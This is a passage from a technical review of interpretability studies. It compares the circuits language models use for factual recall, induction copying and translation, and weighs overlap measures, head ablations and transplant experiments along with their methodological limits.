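The highest overlap was 0.43, between naming a country's capital and naming the country that a city is the capital of. These tasks draw on the same facts and have nearly the same format, so their overlap is a useful guide to what to expect from two versions of recall. It is not far below the 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found, in other models, when they resampled the prompts for a single task. Most pairs of tasks are well below both figures.

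The closest comparison of recall with induction uses the Echo task. After two solved examples, the prompt lists four random tokens and a colon, and the model has to repeat the fourth token. Echo wasn't particularly similar to any other task, including capitals. It overlapped slightly more with the gift, colour and box tasks, which all involve copying from the prompt, and with the task of naming a thing's category.

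Echo is a copying task, but it isn't induction. At the final colon, an ordinary induction head would find an earlier colon and copy the token after it, which is wrong because that token is the answer to the previous example. The model has to learn from the examples to copy the token just before the colon. The low overlap between Echo and capitals therefore suggests that copying a random token and recalling a fact use mostly different connections, but the induction circuit could overlap with recall more or less than Echo's circuit does.

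The researchers also measured cross-task faithfulness by running one task's circuit on another task. The median score was 0.11 between tasks about form and 0.14 between tasks about use, but only 0.01 and 0.05 across the two groups. Although all these scores are low, grouping tasks by which circuits could perform them cleanly separated the tasks about form from those about use, which hadn't happened with IoU. The two capital tasks formed their own group, separate from both the grammar tasks and the tasks that copy from the prompt. The separation became clearer when the researchers repeated the analysis with components and neurons.

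Circuits can therefore share few edges and still partly perform each other's tasks, perhaps because the edges they share are important. Hanna and colleagues compared Echo with the other tasks by IoU, so it's unclear whether an Echo circuit could recall any capitals.

### The MLP blocks in every circuit

Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues extracted includes the MLP blocks. Almost all the edges common to every circuit connect one MLP block to another, even though the model has far more attention heads than MLP blocks. These edges run through the whole depth of the model, so they aren't just an early stage that prepares the input. The researchers call them an "MLP backbone".

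The researchers then removed this backbone from every circuit. The circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. These two results can't both be right if the researchers removed only the edges that all the circuits share. Two circuits of 100 edges with an IoU of 0.11 have about 20 edges in common. The edges shared by all the circuits must be among those 20, so removing them would leave at least 80 in each. If the two circuits differ in size, the larger one would shrink even less. The researchers may have removed all the edges between MLP blocks, including many that only some tasks use. In that case, the small change in IoU means that the circuits overlap about as much outside these connections as within them.

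Li and Subramani also found that the components shared between tasks are mostly MLP blocks, but they found far more overlap. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the gift task, the multiple-choice colour questions, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. With EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

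Much of the gap between 0.11 and 0.56 comes from what the researchers counted. Hanna and colleagues counted edges, and two circuits can both contain an MLP block without sharing any connections to it. Li and Subramani counted components and kept the top 10% for each prompt, so a few dozen MLP blocks can make up much of a circuit.

Gemma 2 2B is the extreme case. It has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of these 234 components has about 23. MLP blocks made up 93.5% of the circuits in one version of this model and 98.5% in the other. Two circuits that each have 22 MLP blocks and one head must share at least 18 of the 26 MLP blocks, so their IoU is at least 0.64 whatever the tasks are. The effect is smaller in Llama-3.2-3B, where two circuits of 70 components that both include all 28 MLP blocks would have an IoU of 0.25 even if they shared no heads.

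Merullo and colleagues' figure doesn't have this problem because they left out MLP blocks. If they had counted all 24 of GPT-2 Medium's MLP blocks as part of both circuits, their figure would have been 88% instead of 78%.

### Components, neurons and features

Overlap between circuits doesn't show how much each task depends on the shared parts, so Li and Subramani also removed circuits. They extracted each circuit from 1,000 prompts and measured accuracy on 200 others. With component circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuit for an unrelated task, a difference called the specificity gap.

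A small gap could mean that removing so many components breaks the model for every task. Li and Subramani checked this by removing matching random sets of components. For most tasks, this did less damage than removing the circuit, although the difference was small for Boolean logic. The circuits therefore contain components that matter, but most of these matter for many tasks. The check is probably least reliable in Gemma 2 2B, where a circuit with about 20 MLP blocks leaves only a handful of others for a matching set.

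Neuron circuits gave the opposite result, with a gap of 29.4 points. Any two tasks had almost no neurons in common, except for the two sets of science questions. This suggests that different tasks use different neurons within the same MLP blocks. If so, induction and recall could both need the same block for different reasons. For example, recall might use some of the block's neurons to retrieve an attribute of France, while induction uses others to help represent the words in a list.

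The drawback of this specificity is that few of the same neurons recur from one prompt to the next, so most of what the model does on a particular prompt is outside the circuit for the task. Some of this is to be expected for factual recall, because different facts are likely to involve different neurons, and a recall circuit might then contain only the neurons they share.

These neuron circuits also leave out attention heads, because Li and Subramani count only neurons inside MLP blocks. This may explain why removing the gift task's neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy on that task, since earlier studies traced the task mainly to attention heads. Induction also depends on attention heads, so a neuron circuit for induction might miss the parts of the model that contribute most to it.

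Hanna and colleagues use "neuron" differently, to mean an individual number in the output of any component, including attention heads. Circuits made of these neurons also had low overlap, but they took up a similar share of the model to circuits made of components. The two sets of neuron results therefore agree only in a general way.

Circuits can also be built from learned features, which researchers obtain by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Li and Subramani tried this in Gemma 2 2B. The feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, with a gap of 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. But they were only slightly more consistent between prompts, so using finer units that are easier to interpret doesn't seem to solve the problem.

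Li and Subramani took only the components that appeared for every prompt and split each pair of circuits into a common part and two exclusive parts. For most tasks, removing the exclusive part harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive part eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. An average gap near zero can therefore hide a task with quite specific components, and recall or induction might be such a task.

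### Two methods for the same task

Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with relevance patching (RelP), which resembles EAP-IG but replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total score constant as it passes back through the layers. RelP also gave a small specificity gap for components (5.4 points) and a large one for neurons (26.8 points), so the main contrast is not specific to one method.

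For the same task in the same model, the component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP had an IoU of only 0.23. This is less than half the 0.56 between circuits for two different tasks when EAP-IG extracts both. EAP-IG also chooses more components from early layers than RelP does. A component circuit therefore depends more on the method than on the task. If one researcher extracts a recall circuit with EAP-IG and another extracts an induction circuit with RelP, a low overlap between them is no evidence that the tasks differ.

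The order is reversed for neurons. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an IoU of 0.16, while the circuits for two unrelated tasks had almost no overlap. The agreement between methods is still low, but the difference suggests that neuron circuits reflect something about the task that both methods can detect.

Both methods also depend on corrupted prompts, which can affect which circuit they find. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need them. They gave the model 100 prompts per task, each in five paraphrases, and calculated how its error would respond to small changes in its weights. Averaging over the paraphrases should cancel out much of the effect of wording while keeping the effect of the task. In tests on six tasks in GPT-2 small, the method ranked attention heads about as well as EAP and EAP-IG did, and sometimes better when the circuit was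 small.

### Early heads and recall heads in GPT-2 small

Zhang and colleagues then used these gradients to ask whether 12 tasks use each part of GPT-2 small in the same way. For every head and MLP matrix, they found the few directions in its weights that mattered most to each task. They compared tasks s and t by

overlap = ‖UₛᵀUₜ‖² / min(rₛ, rₜ)

where Uₛ and Uₜ contain the directions for the two tasks, rₛ and rₜ are the numbers of directions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if one task's directions all lie within the other's, and 0 if the two sets are perpendicular. This is more informative than checking whether a head is in both circuits, because two tasks can use the same head in different directions.

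Nine attention heads in layers 0 to 2 were important to most tasks, and Zhang and colleagues call them universal. To test this, they kept only the part of the residual stream that lies along these heads' directions and measured the gap between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's score. The gap shifted in the right answer's favor on all 12 tasks, by 0.86 to 4.51. When they used 22 random units instead, it shifted toward the wrong answer on 11 of the 12 tasks.

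A unit is labeled "universal" if it scores above the 90th percentile for overlap across tasks, so around 17 of the model's 168 units would qualify however little the tasks had in common. The test on the residual stream is better evidence that these heads do something generally useful.

The researchers describe factual recall as the most isolated family of tasks. Its two tasks are naming a country's capital and naming the country a person comes from. The units specific to this family raised the score by 0.59 on the first task and 0.82 on the second, and had almost no effect on the other tasks. They include two heads according to the text but only one according to the table. Recall isn't isolated from the rest of the model, however, since the universal heads raised the scores on the same two tasks by more (1.47 and 1.25).

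Another head, L8H11, mattered most for capitals but also helped with people's countries and with two tasks unrelated to recall. Lv and colleagues had seen the same head move the country's name to the last position when their prompts included examples. The two studies used quite different methods, so their agreement makes it more likely that L8H11 takes part in recall.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test induction, but they write that the literature typically associates their early heads with it. This doesn't fit what is known about GPT-2 small. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described the gift-task circuit in this model and placed its induction heads in layers 5 and 6. They also identified two previous-token heads, L2H2 and L4H11, neither of which is among the nine universal heads. Their circuit includes one of the nine, L0H1, but they classified it as a head that detects repeated tokens.

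A head in layer 0 cannot be an induction head, because induction heads need a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Some of the universal heads may supply information that induction heads use, but the fact that many tasks share these early heads is not evidence that the tasks also share induction heads.

This method is also limited in what it can show about induction because, for attention heads, Zhang and colleagues analysed only the matrices that determine what a head copies, not those that determine where it attends. The method would therefore miss a difference between two tasks that copy in the same directions but find the word to copy by different rules.

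### Attention architecture

*Architecture, Not Scale* is the only one of these studies that tests both induction on random tokens and ordinary factual recall by removing heads. For each task, it counts how many heads must be removed before the model loses 80% of its performance. The last two columns use either all the facts that a model can recall or only those that all three models in its family can recall.

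| Model | Induction | Recall, facts the model knows | Recall, facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The paper attributes the difference between the families to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia doesn't. It acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokens and training method. The factual prompts differ too, since Pythia completes a sentence and Qwen2.5 answers a question.

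A single removal can also disable more heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six heads share each set of matrices, and the experiment removes all six at once. Six removals could therefore disable up to 36 of the model's 336 heads, or 11%. In Pythia-1.4B, 22 removals disable 22 of 384 heads, or 6%. Measured by the share of heads disabled, induction may not be more concentrated in Qwen2.5. The difference in recall is too large for this to explain, because a single removal disables at most 2% of the heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the 50 heads in Pythia-1.4B make up 13%.

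The columns are not enough to conclude that recall is more spread out than induction in Pythia and more concentrated in Qwen2.5. The result for Pythia-6.9B depends heavily on which facts are used, as recall needs 93 removals with the facts that all three models know and only 4 with the larger set. In Pythia-160M, 135 removals are nearly all of the model's 144 heads, and the model couldn't do the induction task even before any heads were removed.

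The procedure also differs between tasks. The paper appears to rank heads for induction by how strongly they attend to the token after the earlier match, but it ranks heads for the gift task by how much damage removing them does. A head that is necessary for induction but has a different attention pattern would come late in the first ranking, so the count for induction may be too high.

Such a head could well exist in layer 0 of the larger Qwen2.5 models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing one group of heads in that layer reduced recall accuracy by 97.2%, and the same group contained the most important heads for the gift task. The simplest explanation is that these heads do something basic that most tasks need, such as preparing the representation of each token. The heads with the strongest induction pattern are mainly in layers 14 to 20. The experiment didn't test whether removing the layer-0 group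 also stops induction, or whether removing the induction heads harms recall, so it can't show a dissociation between recall and induction.

The text and tables are inconsistent on some of these results. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, one removal is enough to break recall according to the table and one passage, but another passage gives the number as eight. The text attributes the 97.2% to removing one group of heads in layer 0, while the table's caption attributes it to removing every head in that layer. The bottleneck would be narrower if the text is correct, but it is in the first layer either way.

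### Why the studies seem to clash

Some results appear to conflict because researchers differ in whether they set aside the general parts of the model before comparing tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe recall as isolated after putting the universal heads in a separate category. Li and Subramani remove whole circuits, including the general parts, and find little task specificity. A recall circuit with many general components and one or two special heads would produce both results.

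The studies also cover different stages of the computation. Variengien and Winsor, who found that the important components change from prompt to prompt, looked at components that affect the answer directly. Many of these are specific to a particular answer, such as the name of one city. Li and Subramani, who found that the important components mostly stay the same, also included those that contribute indirectly, many of which are MLP blocks that are necessary for any prompt.

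The studies also used different models, which makes their results harder to compare. The high overlap in attention heads comes from GPT-2 Medium, where each head has its own key and value matrices. Most of the models in Hanna and colleagues' study, and all of those in Li and Subramani's, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share these matrices. Averages over several models also hide differences between them, such as the unusually large share of MLP blocks in Gemma 2's circuits.

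In all of these studies, pairs of tasks that need similar operations tend to have more circuit overlap than other pairs, at least when the unit is small enough for overlap to vary. These pairs include the capitals task and the reverse task, the gift task and the colour task, and the two sets of science questions. The studies differ much more on how large the overlap is than on which tasks are alike.

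### Whether shared parts mean a shared algorithm

Li and Subramani object that earlier studies took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether unrelated tasks share them too. They found that addition and science questions share many components, although the two tasks seem to need quite different steps. One of the three heads in all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B gives 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. Heads often do this when nothing in the prompt is relevant to their function, so this head's presence in every circuit doesn't show how the model solves any of the tasks.

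A shared head can help one task and harm another. Zhang and colleagues found that two heads were particularly important for comparing numbers. One of them, L10H7, was already known from the gift task, where it lowers the score of the right name. Zhang and colleagues write that the pair had no significant effect on other tasks, but their table shows a significant fall of 0.50 on the gift task. An overlap score would count L10H7 as common to both circuits despite its opposite effects.

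Merullo and colleagues' intervention on the colour task is stronger evidence for a shared algorithm than their 78% figure. GPT-2 Medium was right on only 49.6% of the colour prompts, and when it was wrong, it always gave one of the other two colours. In the gift task, a few heads prevent this kind of mistake by marking the wrong name so that later heads don't copy it. These heads were also active in the colour task, but they attended to all the colours instead of just the wrong ones. Another head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. When the researchers forced this head and three of the marking heads to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

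The accuracy was expected to rise, since the researchers' change specified which colours were wrong. More importantly, the heads later in the model that copy the answer attended less to the wrong colours, as they do to the wrong name in the gift task, and on average they contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore works in the same way in both tasks. Counting shared heads would not have revealed this, because the four heads that the researchers changed were not among the 25 that the circuits have in common.

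This kind of test would be informative for induction and recall, because the two tasks could share an algorithm but few components, or share most of their MLP blocks but use them differently. None of the six studies ran it on those two tasks. Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks whose answers are both in the prompt. Variengien and Winsor changed the request, meaning the model's representation of what to retrieve, in both induction and recall, but they always patched between two prompts from the same task. It is therefore unknown whether the parts of the model that look up a fact could use a request from an induction prompt.

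## Removing and transplanting heads

Removing the attention heads that one task needs can show whether a model can still do another task without them. Transplanting a head's output from one prompt into another can show what kind of information the head carries. Researchers have used such experiments to compare induction with translation, and copying from the prompt with factual recall.

### Copying a token and copying a word

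Feucht and colleagues ran the most direct test of induction against translation. They looked for token and concept induction heads in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and gave every head two scores, both based on activation patching.

The concept copying score uses names and words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing). The clean prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, and finally just "w". In the corrupted prompt, other random tokens replace the whole first half, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers ran the corrupted prompt but gave one head its output from the clean prompt, at the last random token before the final "w". They then measured how much this raised the probability of "ax":

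concept copying score = average of [P(ax | corrupted prompt, head patched) − P(ax | corrupted prompt)]

At the patched position, the next token is "w", so a head that copies one token at a time would not be expected to carry information about "ax". A head that makes "ax" more likely has probably copied the whole word. The token copying score uses random tokens instead of the word and measures the probability of the next token.

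The researchers also checked whether some heads copy several arbitrary tokens at once. A few heads made a later random token more likely, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words and names.

The two scores mostly identify different heads. They were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama 3 8B. Token induction heads tend to attend to the token they are about to copy, while concept induction heads tend to attend to the last token of the word ("wing"). The concept heads are mostly in early to middle layers, while the token heads are more scattered and more often in late layers. Each model also has a few heads that seem to do both kinds of induction.

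A single concept head has a very small effect. In Llama 2 7B, head 1 in layer 14 scores about ten times higher than any other, but patching it raises the probability of the word's second token by only 0.0011. The ranking therefore needs support from experiments that change many heads at once.

### Losing one kind of copying

Feucht and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring heads of each kind and tested the models on their vocabulary lists. These are two parallel numbered lists, and the model has to supply the last item of the second. The format is the same for every task, so differences between tasks can't come from the layout of the prompt. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

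| Task | Example | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | comes look → comes look | fails | unaffected |
| Translation | chiens → dogs | unaffected | falls sharply |
| Synonyms and antonyms | messy → neat | unaffected | falls sharply |
| Copying English words | begin → begin | unaffected | unaffected |
| Changing to capitals | begin → BEGIN | unaffected | unaffected |

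This is a double dissociation between induction and translation. Both removals take out the same number of heads, so each serves as a control for the other. The model can still copy English words after either removal, which makes sense if it can copy a familiar word by its tokens or by its meaning.

Without some of their token induction heads, two Llama models copied the meaning of longer texts but not the exact wording. Llama 2 7B can normally repeat a sentence exactly, but with 32 of these heads removed, it turned "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and moved other phrases around. Llama 3 8B rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single line that does the same thing. Lasnier and colleagues found the reverse in whole-sentence translation, where a model without its translation heads often repeated the source sentence.

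The separation is weaker for single-token words. When the researchers controlled for word length in Llama 2 7B, removing concept heads impaired the translation of single-token French words less than that of longer ones. They suggest that token heads may help translate words that are a single token. Researchers often choose single-token answers for convenience, so other studies may be testing the cases in which induction and translation are hardest to tell apart.

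The results also varied between models. Llama 3 8B gave similar results to Llama 2 7B, except that it seems to use both kinds of head to change words to capitals. In OLMo 2 7B, removing concept heads also reduced accuracy at copying nonsense, and the two sets of heads overlap more. In Pythia 6.9B, removing token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms as well as nonsense copying. The researchers say they have no good explanation for this, but suggest that Pythia's two kinds of induction may be partly fused because it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. But Pythia also differs from the other models in its design and training data, so the amount of training may not be the reason.

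Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, also tested the role of induction heads in copying, by comparing the effects of removing induction heads and random heads. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability of the word that had come after it in the list. This probability fell from 0.00417 with one induction head removed to 0.00018 with 100 removed in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.043 to 0.014 in instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Removing random heads often raised the probability, possibly because some of those heads normally work against copying. The method reveals little about Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly favoured the following word even when intact.

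Bajaj and colleagues also had Llama and Qwen repeat lists of 14 letters after giving them examples of the task. Removing induction heads again hurt performance more than removing random heads. Both experiments support the part of the dissociation about verbatim copying, but neither includes translation.

### Transplanting a meaning or a language

A third kind of head, the function vector head, is also important for translation. Its output tells the model which task the examples in a prompt show. Todd and colleagues introduced a way of finding these heads in 2024, and Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe and use it. For a task such as giving antonyms, it works as follows:

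1. Run the model on many prompts that each contain ten worked examples, and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. On these shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

Function vector heads are the heads that help most across many tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. When Yin and Steinhardt added this vector to the residual stream on shuffled prompts, most of the models they tested recovered most of their accuracy.

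Feucht and colleagues found that removing function vector heads harms translation, just as removing concept induction heads does, so removing heads alone can't show how the two kinds differ. To find out, they transplanted the heads' outputs at the last position from one translation prompt into another, using the same kind of prompt as Dumas and colleagues.

Transplanting the outputs of concept induction heads from one translation prompt into another changed the word but not the output language. In one case, the source prompt was for translating the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, and the target prompt was for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama 2 7B produced the Chinese word for "child". Transplanting worked best with about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, which is also roughly the number of concept heads whose removal best separated translation from nonsense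 copying.

By contrast, when the researchers transplanted the outputs of function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. The function vector heads therefore seem to carry the output language, while the concept heads carry the meaning. Lasnier and colleagues' language heads, whose outputs also depend on the target language, may do the same job in translation as the function vector heads.

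The language transplant doesn't always work. Moving the function vector heads' outputs from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian. The transplant that worked switched the answer from Russian to English, which Lasnier and colleagues consider the default language of the model they studied. Part of the effect might therefore come from removing the Russian signal, which would let the model fall back on English. Dumas and colleagues did get Italian answers by transplanting the whole residual stream, so the stream must contain language information that the function vector heads don't fully supply.

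Meaning and language also aren't entirely separate at the level of heads. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also has the highest function vector score, by a large margin. Across all heads, the two scores have a weak positive correlation in every model.

### Whether translation is a kind of induction

These results have two possible interpretations. The first is that translation is a form of induction that copies a meaning instead of a token. In the vocabulary lists, the model has to match an item's number in the second list to the same number in the first, then retrieve what came after it. An induction head does something similar with a repeated word, but here the model also has to express what it retrieves in the right language.

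On the other reading, translation has its own circuit. It uses different heads, which attend to different tokens, and a model can lose either set and still do the task that depends on the other. Translation also has steps that verbatim copying doesn't need. The model has to represent the output language and find the right word in it. Zhang and colleagues' word-level study attributes finding the word mainly to late MLP blocks.

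Whether the two kinds of copying count as the same circuit depends mostly on whether we compare components or algorithms. They seem to use separate heads, at least in the Llama models, but both involve finding an earlier item and carrying information from it to the current position. This similarity may be partly due to the numbered lists, which give the model a repeated cue to match. However, the concept heads also carried the word's meaning in the transplants, where the prompts had no numbers. So several forms of translation seem to share the copying step, even if the way the model finds the source word varies.

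Feucht et al. did not test factual recall, but concept heads might be involved in it. Meng et al. and Geva et al. found that models gather facts about a subject at the last token of its name. Concept heads tend to attend to this position, and Feucht et al. identified them using names from a dataset of facts. If some of the heads that extract "Paris" from "France" also carry the meaning of "chiens", translation could have more in common with recall than with verbatim copying.

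### Induction heads and tasks with examples

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They ranked induction heads by how strongly they attend to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence in a repeated random sequence. For each kind of head, they took the top 2% in each model.

The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the models, and shared 5–15% of their heads in the other five. This low overlap is weak evidence that the two kinds of head are unrelated, because the top 2% is only about three heads in GPT-2 small and 20 in the largest Pythia model, and two random sets of this size would also share few heads or none. An overlap of 5–15% is above the 2% expected by chance. The two scores are also related, since in most of the models function vector heads ranked around the 90th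 to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

The researchers then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, each with ten examples in the prompt. Removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, and the difference was larger in bigger models. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, possibly because some induction heads also carry function vectors.

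To check this, they repeated the experiment but left the top 2% of the other kind of head in place each time. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads, but removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had similar effects.

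Olsson and colleagues had instead measured in-context learning by how much a model's predictions improve as a text goes on. On this measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger. The two findings are compatible because ordinary text contains many repeated phrases and names that induction heads can help predict, while there is little to copy in a task such as giving antonyms.

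The ablations aren't a completely even comparison. The researchers chose function vector heads for their causal effect on tasks with examples, although they used separate tasks to choose the heads and to test the models. They chose induction heads only by their attention pattern on random tokens, so it isn't surprising that function vector heads matter more for tasks with examples. The experiment also didn't include random copying, so it can't show whether function vector heads matter for induction.

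Function vectors could still explain some of the overlap between translation and factual recall. The same heads produce a different vector for each of many tasks. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals, these heads should produce a vector for "give the capital", just as they produce one for "give the English word" after several translations. The circuits for the two prompts would then share these heads. A plain prompt such as "The capital of France is" has no examples for the heads to use, so its circuit might not include them.

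### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Recall and copying compete when a prompt contains a false statement. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. A model can copy "London" from the prompt or recall "Warsaw" from memory. They paired each of 248 countries with every wrong capital, which gave 62,992 prompts, including alternative names.

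For each head, the researchers converted its output into word scores and subtracted the score of one answer from the score of the other. In Pythia-1.4b, a head in layer 15 consistently favoured the stored answer, and they called it a memory head. A head in layer 19 favoured the answer from the prompt. They then multiplied these heads' outputs by different factors to see whether the model's answers changed:

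| Change to Pythia-1.4b | Answers from the prompt | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 43% |
| Memory head multiplied by −0.7 | 86.2% | 4% |
| Memory head strengthened | not given | 50% |

A factor of −0.7 reverses what the head writes rather than just removing it, so a head that used to favour "Warsaw" now works against it. The experiment shows that the head can control the answer, but not that the model needs it to recall the capital. Strengthening the head had much less effect. Yu and colleagues suggest this may be because MLP blocks also contribute to recall.

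The memory head's matrices mainly promote geographical words. When the researchers applied the same change to facts from many fields, the model gave fewer answers from the prompt, fewer from memory, and more that were neither. The head is therefore better described as handling places than as retrieving facts in general.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that are closer to induction, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with "Google", by copying the word that followed the same phrase earlier, or with "Apple", the fact it learned in training. GPT-2 small gave the copied word the higher score in 96% of 10,000 prompts. The scores of both words rose through the layers, so the model seems to keep retrieving the fact even when it outputs the copied word.

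Two heads in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution in favour of the fact. These heads suppress copying and don't appear to retrieve the fact. Both attend mainly to "Google" and lower its score. They do nothing in particular to raise the score of "Apple", which wins because the score of "Google" falls. When the researchers multiplied the attention that these heads give to the false word by five, the true word scored higher than the false one in about 50% of prompts instead of 4%. In Pythia 6.9B, a similar change to three heads of this kind raised the figure from 30% to about 50%.

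In GPT-2 small, L10H0 is one of the heads that most strongly promote the copied word. Lv and colleagues had found that the same head moves the country's name when the model recalls a capital, so it seems to do a similar job in recall and in copying. The evidence for copying comes from reading the head's output, not from removing the head, so it doesn't show how much the model depends on the head.

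Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) replicated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They found that GPT-2 small could recall only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts, although the original study was meant to include only facts the model could recall. After correcting this, they reproduced the results on heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialised. One head strongly promoted the copied word, but support for the fact was spread over several heads.

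Dotsinski and colleagues also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?". This markedly lowered the score of the false word, as expected if the model had been continuing a repeated phrase rather than accepting a new definition. Over half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and changing the two suppressing heads was ineffective for subjects rare in the dataset.

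### Heads for reading and heads for remembering

Newer models provide better evidence for separate heads. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) studied question answering in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Some questions came with a passage that contained a false answer, and others came with no passage, so the model had to rely on memory. They traced each answer back through the model to estimate how much every head had contributed, and gave each head the score

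D = average contribution to answers from the passage − average contribution to answers from memory

The in-context heads are the 100 with the highest scores, and the parametric heads are the 100 with the lowest. The two sets can't overlap, because they come from opposite ends of the same ranking. A head that contributes equally to both kinds of answer gets a score near zero and is in neither set. So the lack of overlap isn't evidence of separate circuits, and the useful evidence comes from removing the heads.

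In Llama 3.1 8B, removing parametric heads sharply reduced the model's ability to answer from memory but had little effect when it could read the answer in a passage. When the passage was false, the model became slightly better at giving the passage's answer. Removing in-context heads greatly reduced its ability to answer from a passage and noticeably harmed its answers from memory. Removing random heads had almost no effect. The results held on a second set of questions that the researchers hadn't used to choose the heads.

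This is only half of a double dissociation, because recall needs some of the in-context heads even though answering from a passage doesn't seem to need the parametric heads. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by dividing the in-context heads into retrieval heads, which copy the answer from the passage, and task heads, which process the question and so are needed even when there is no passage. If this explanation is right, removing only the retrieval heads should leave recall intact.

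The two answers therefore depend on partly separate heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads are much more important for stored knowledge than for reading, but the two tasks share heads that process the question. In GPT-2 small, the heads that favor the fact over the copied word mostly act on the copied word, and at least one important head moves words in both tasks. Finding an answer in a passage is also a broader task than induction, since the question rarely repeats the exact words that come before the answer. These experiments are therefore better evidence about reading and remembering than about the narrow copying that defines an induction head.

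### Attention patterns and what a task depends on

Many studies identify induction heads by where they attend, on the assumption that a head with the right pattern does the corresponding job. A June 2026 study, Xu's *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), tested this assumption with four tasks in three models of about a billion active parameters. None of the tasks is induction, recall or translation, but one is the gift task. For each model, Xu selected heads by their attention patterns and removed them as a group. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

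| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Have the induction pattern | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Attend to the recipient's name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the giver's name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The same kind of head can be essential in one model and unnecessary or even harmful in another. Induction heads hardly matter in any of the three models, although they are part of the gift-task circuits that researchers found in GPT-2 models. In Pythia 1B, the heads that attend to the recipient's name appear to copy the answer, but the model does slightly better without them.

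The mismatch was even clearer in a task where the prompt states which city each of two people lives in and then asks about one of them. In Pythia 1B, removing five heads that attend to the right city raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. Four of the five mainly attend to the start of the text, and their attention to the city seems to be a side effect. That explanation didn't work in OLMo 1B, where several heads that mainly attend to the start of the text do support the task.

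Xu compared each removal with removing ten random sets of heads from the same layers. This comparison matters most in the first layer. In OLMo 1B, removing five first-layer heads selected for continuing sequences, such as the days of the week, lowered accuracy by 81 points, but removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by an average of 57.5 points. Without the comparison, the selected heads would have seemed far more specific to the task than they are.

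Yin and Steinhardt, like Bajaj and colleagues, chose induction heads by attention pattern, so their sets may include heads that don't copy and leave out some that do. Feucht and colleagues chose theirs by the effect of patching. In Llama 2 7B, their token copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token, so attention accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the score. The concept copying score had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the last token of a word. Attention patterns are therefore a reasonable way to find candidate heads, but only an intervention can show that a task depends on them.

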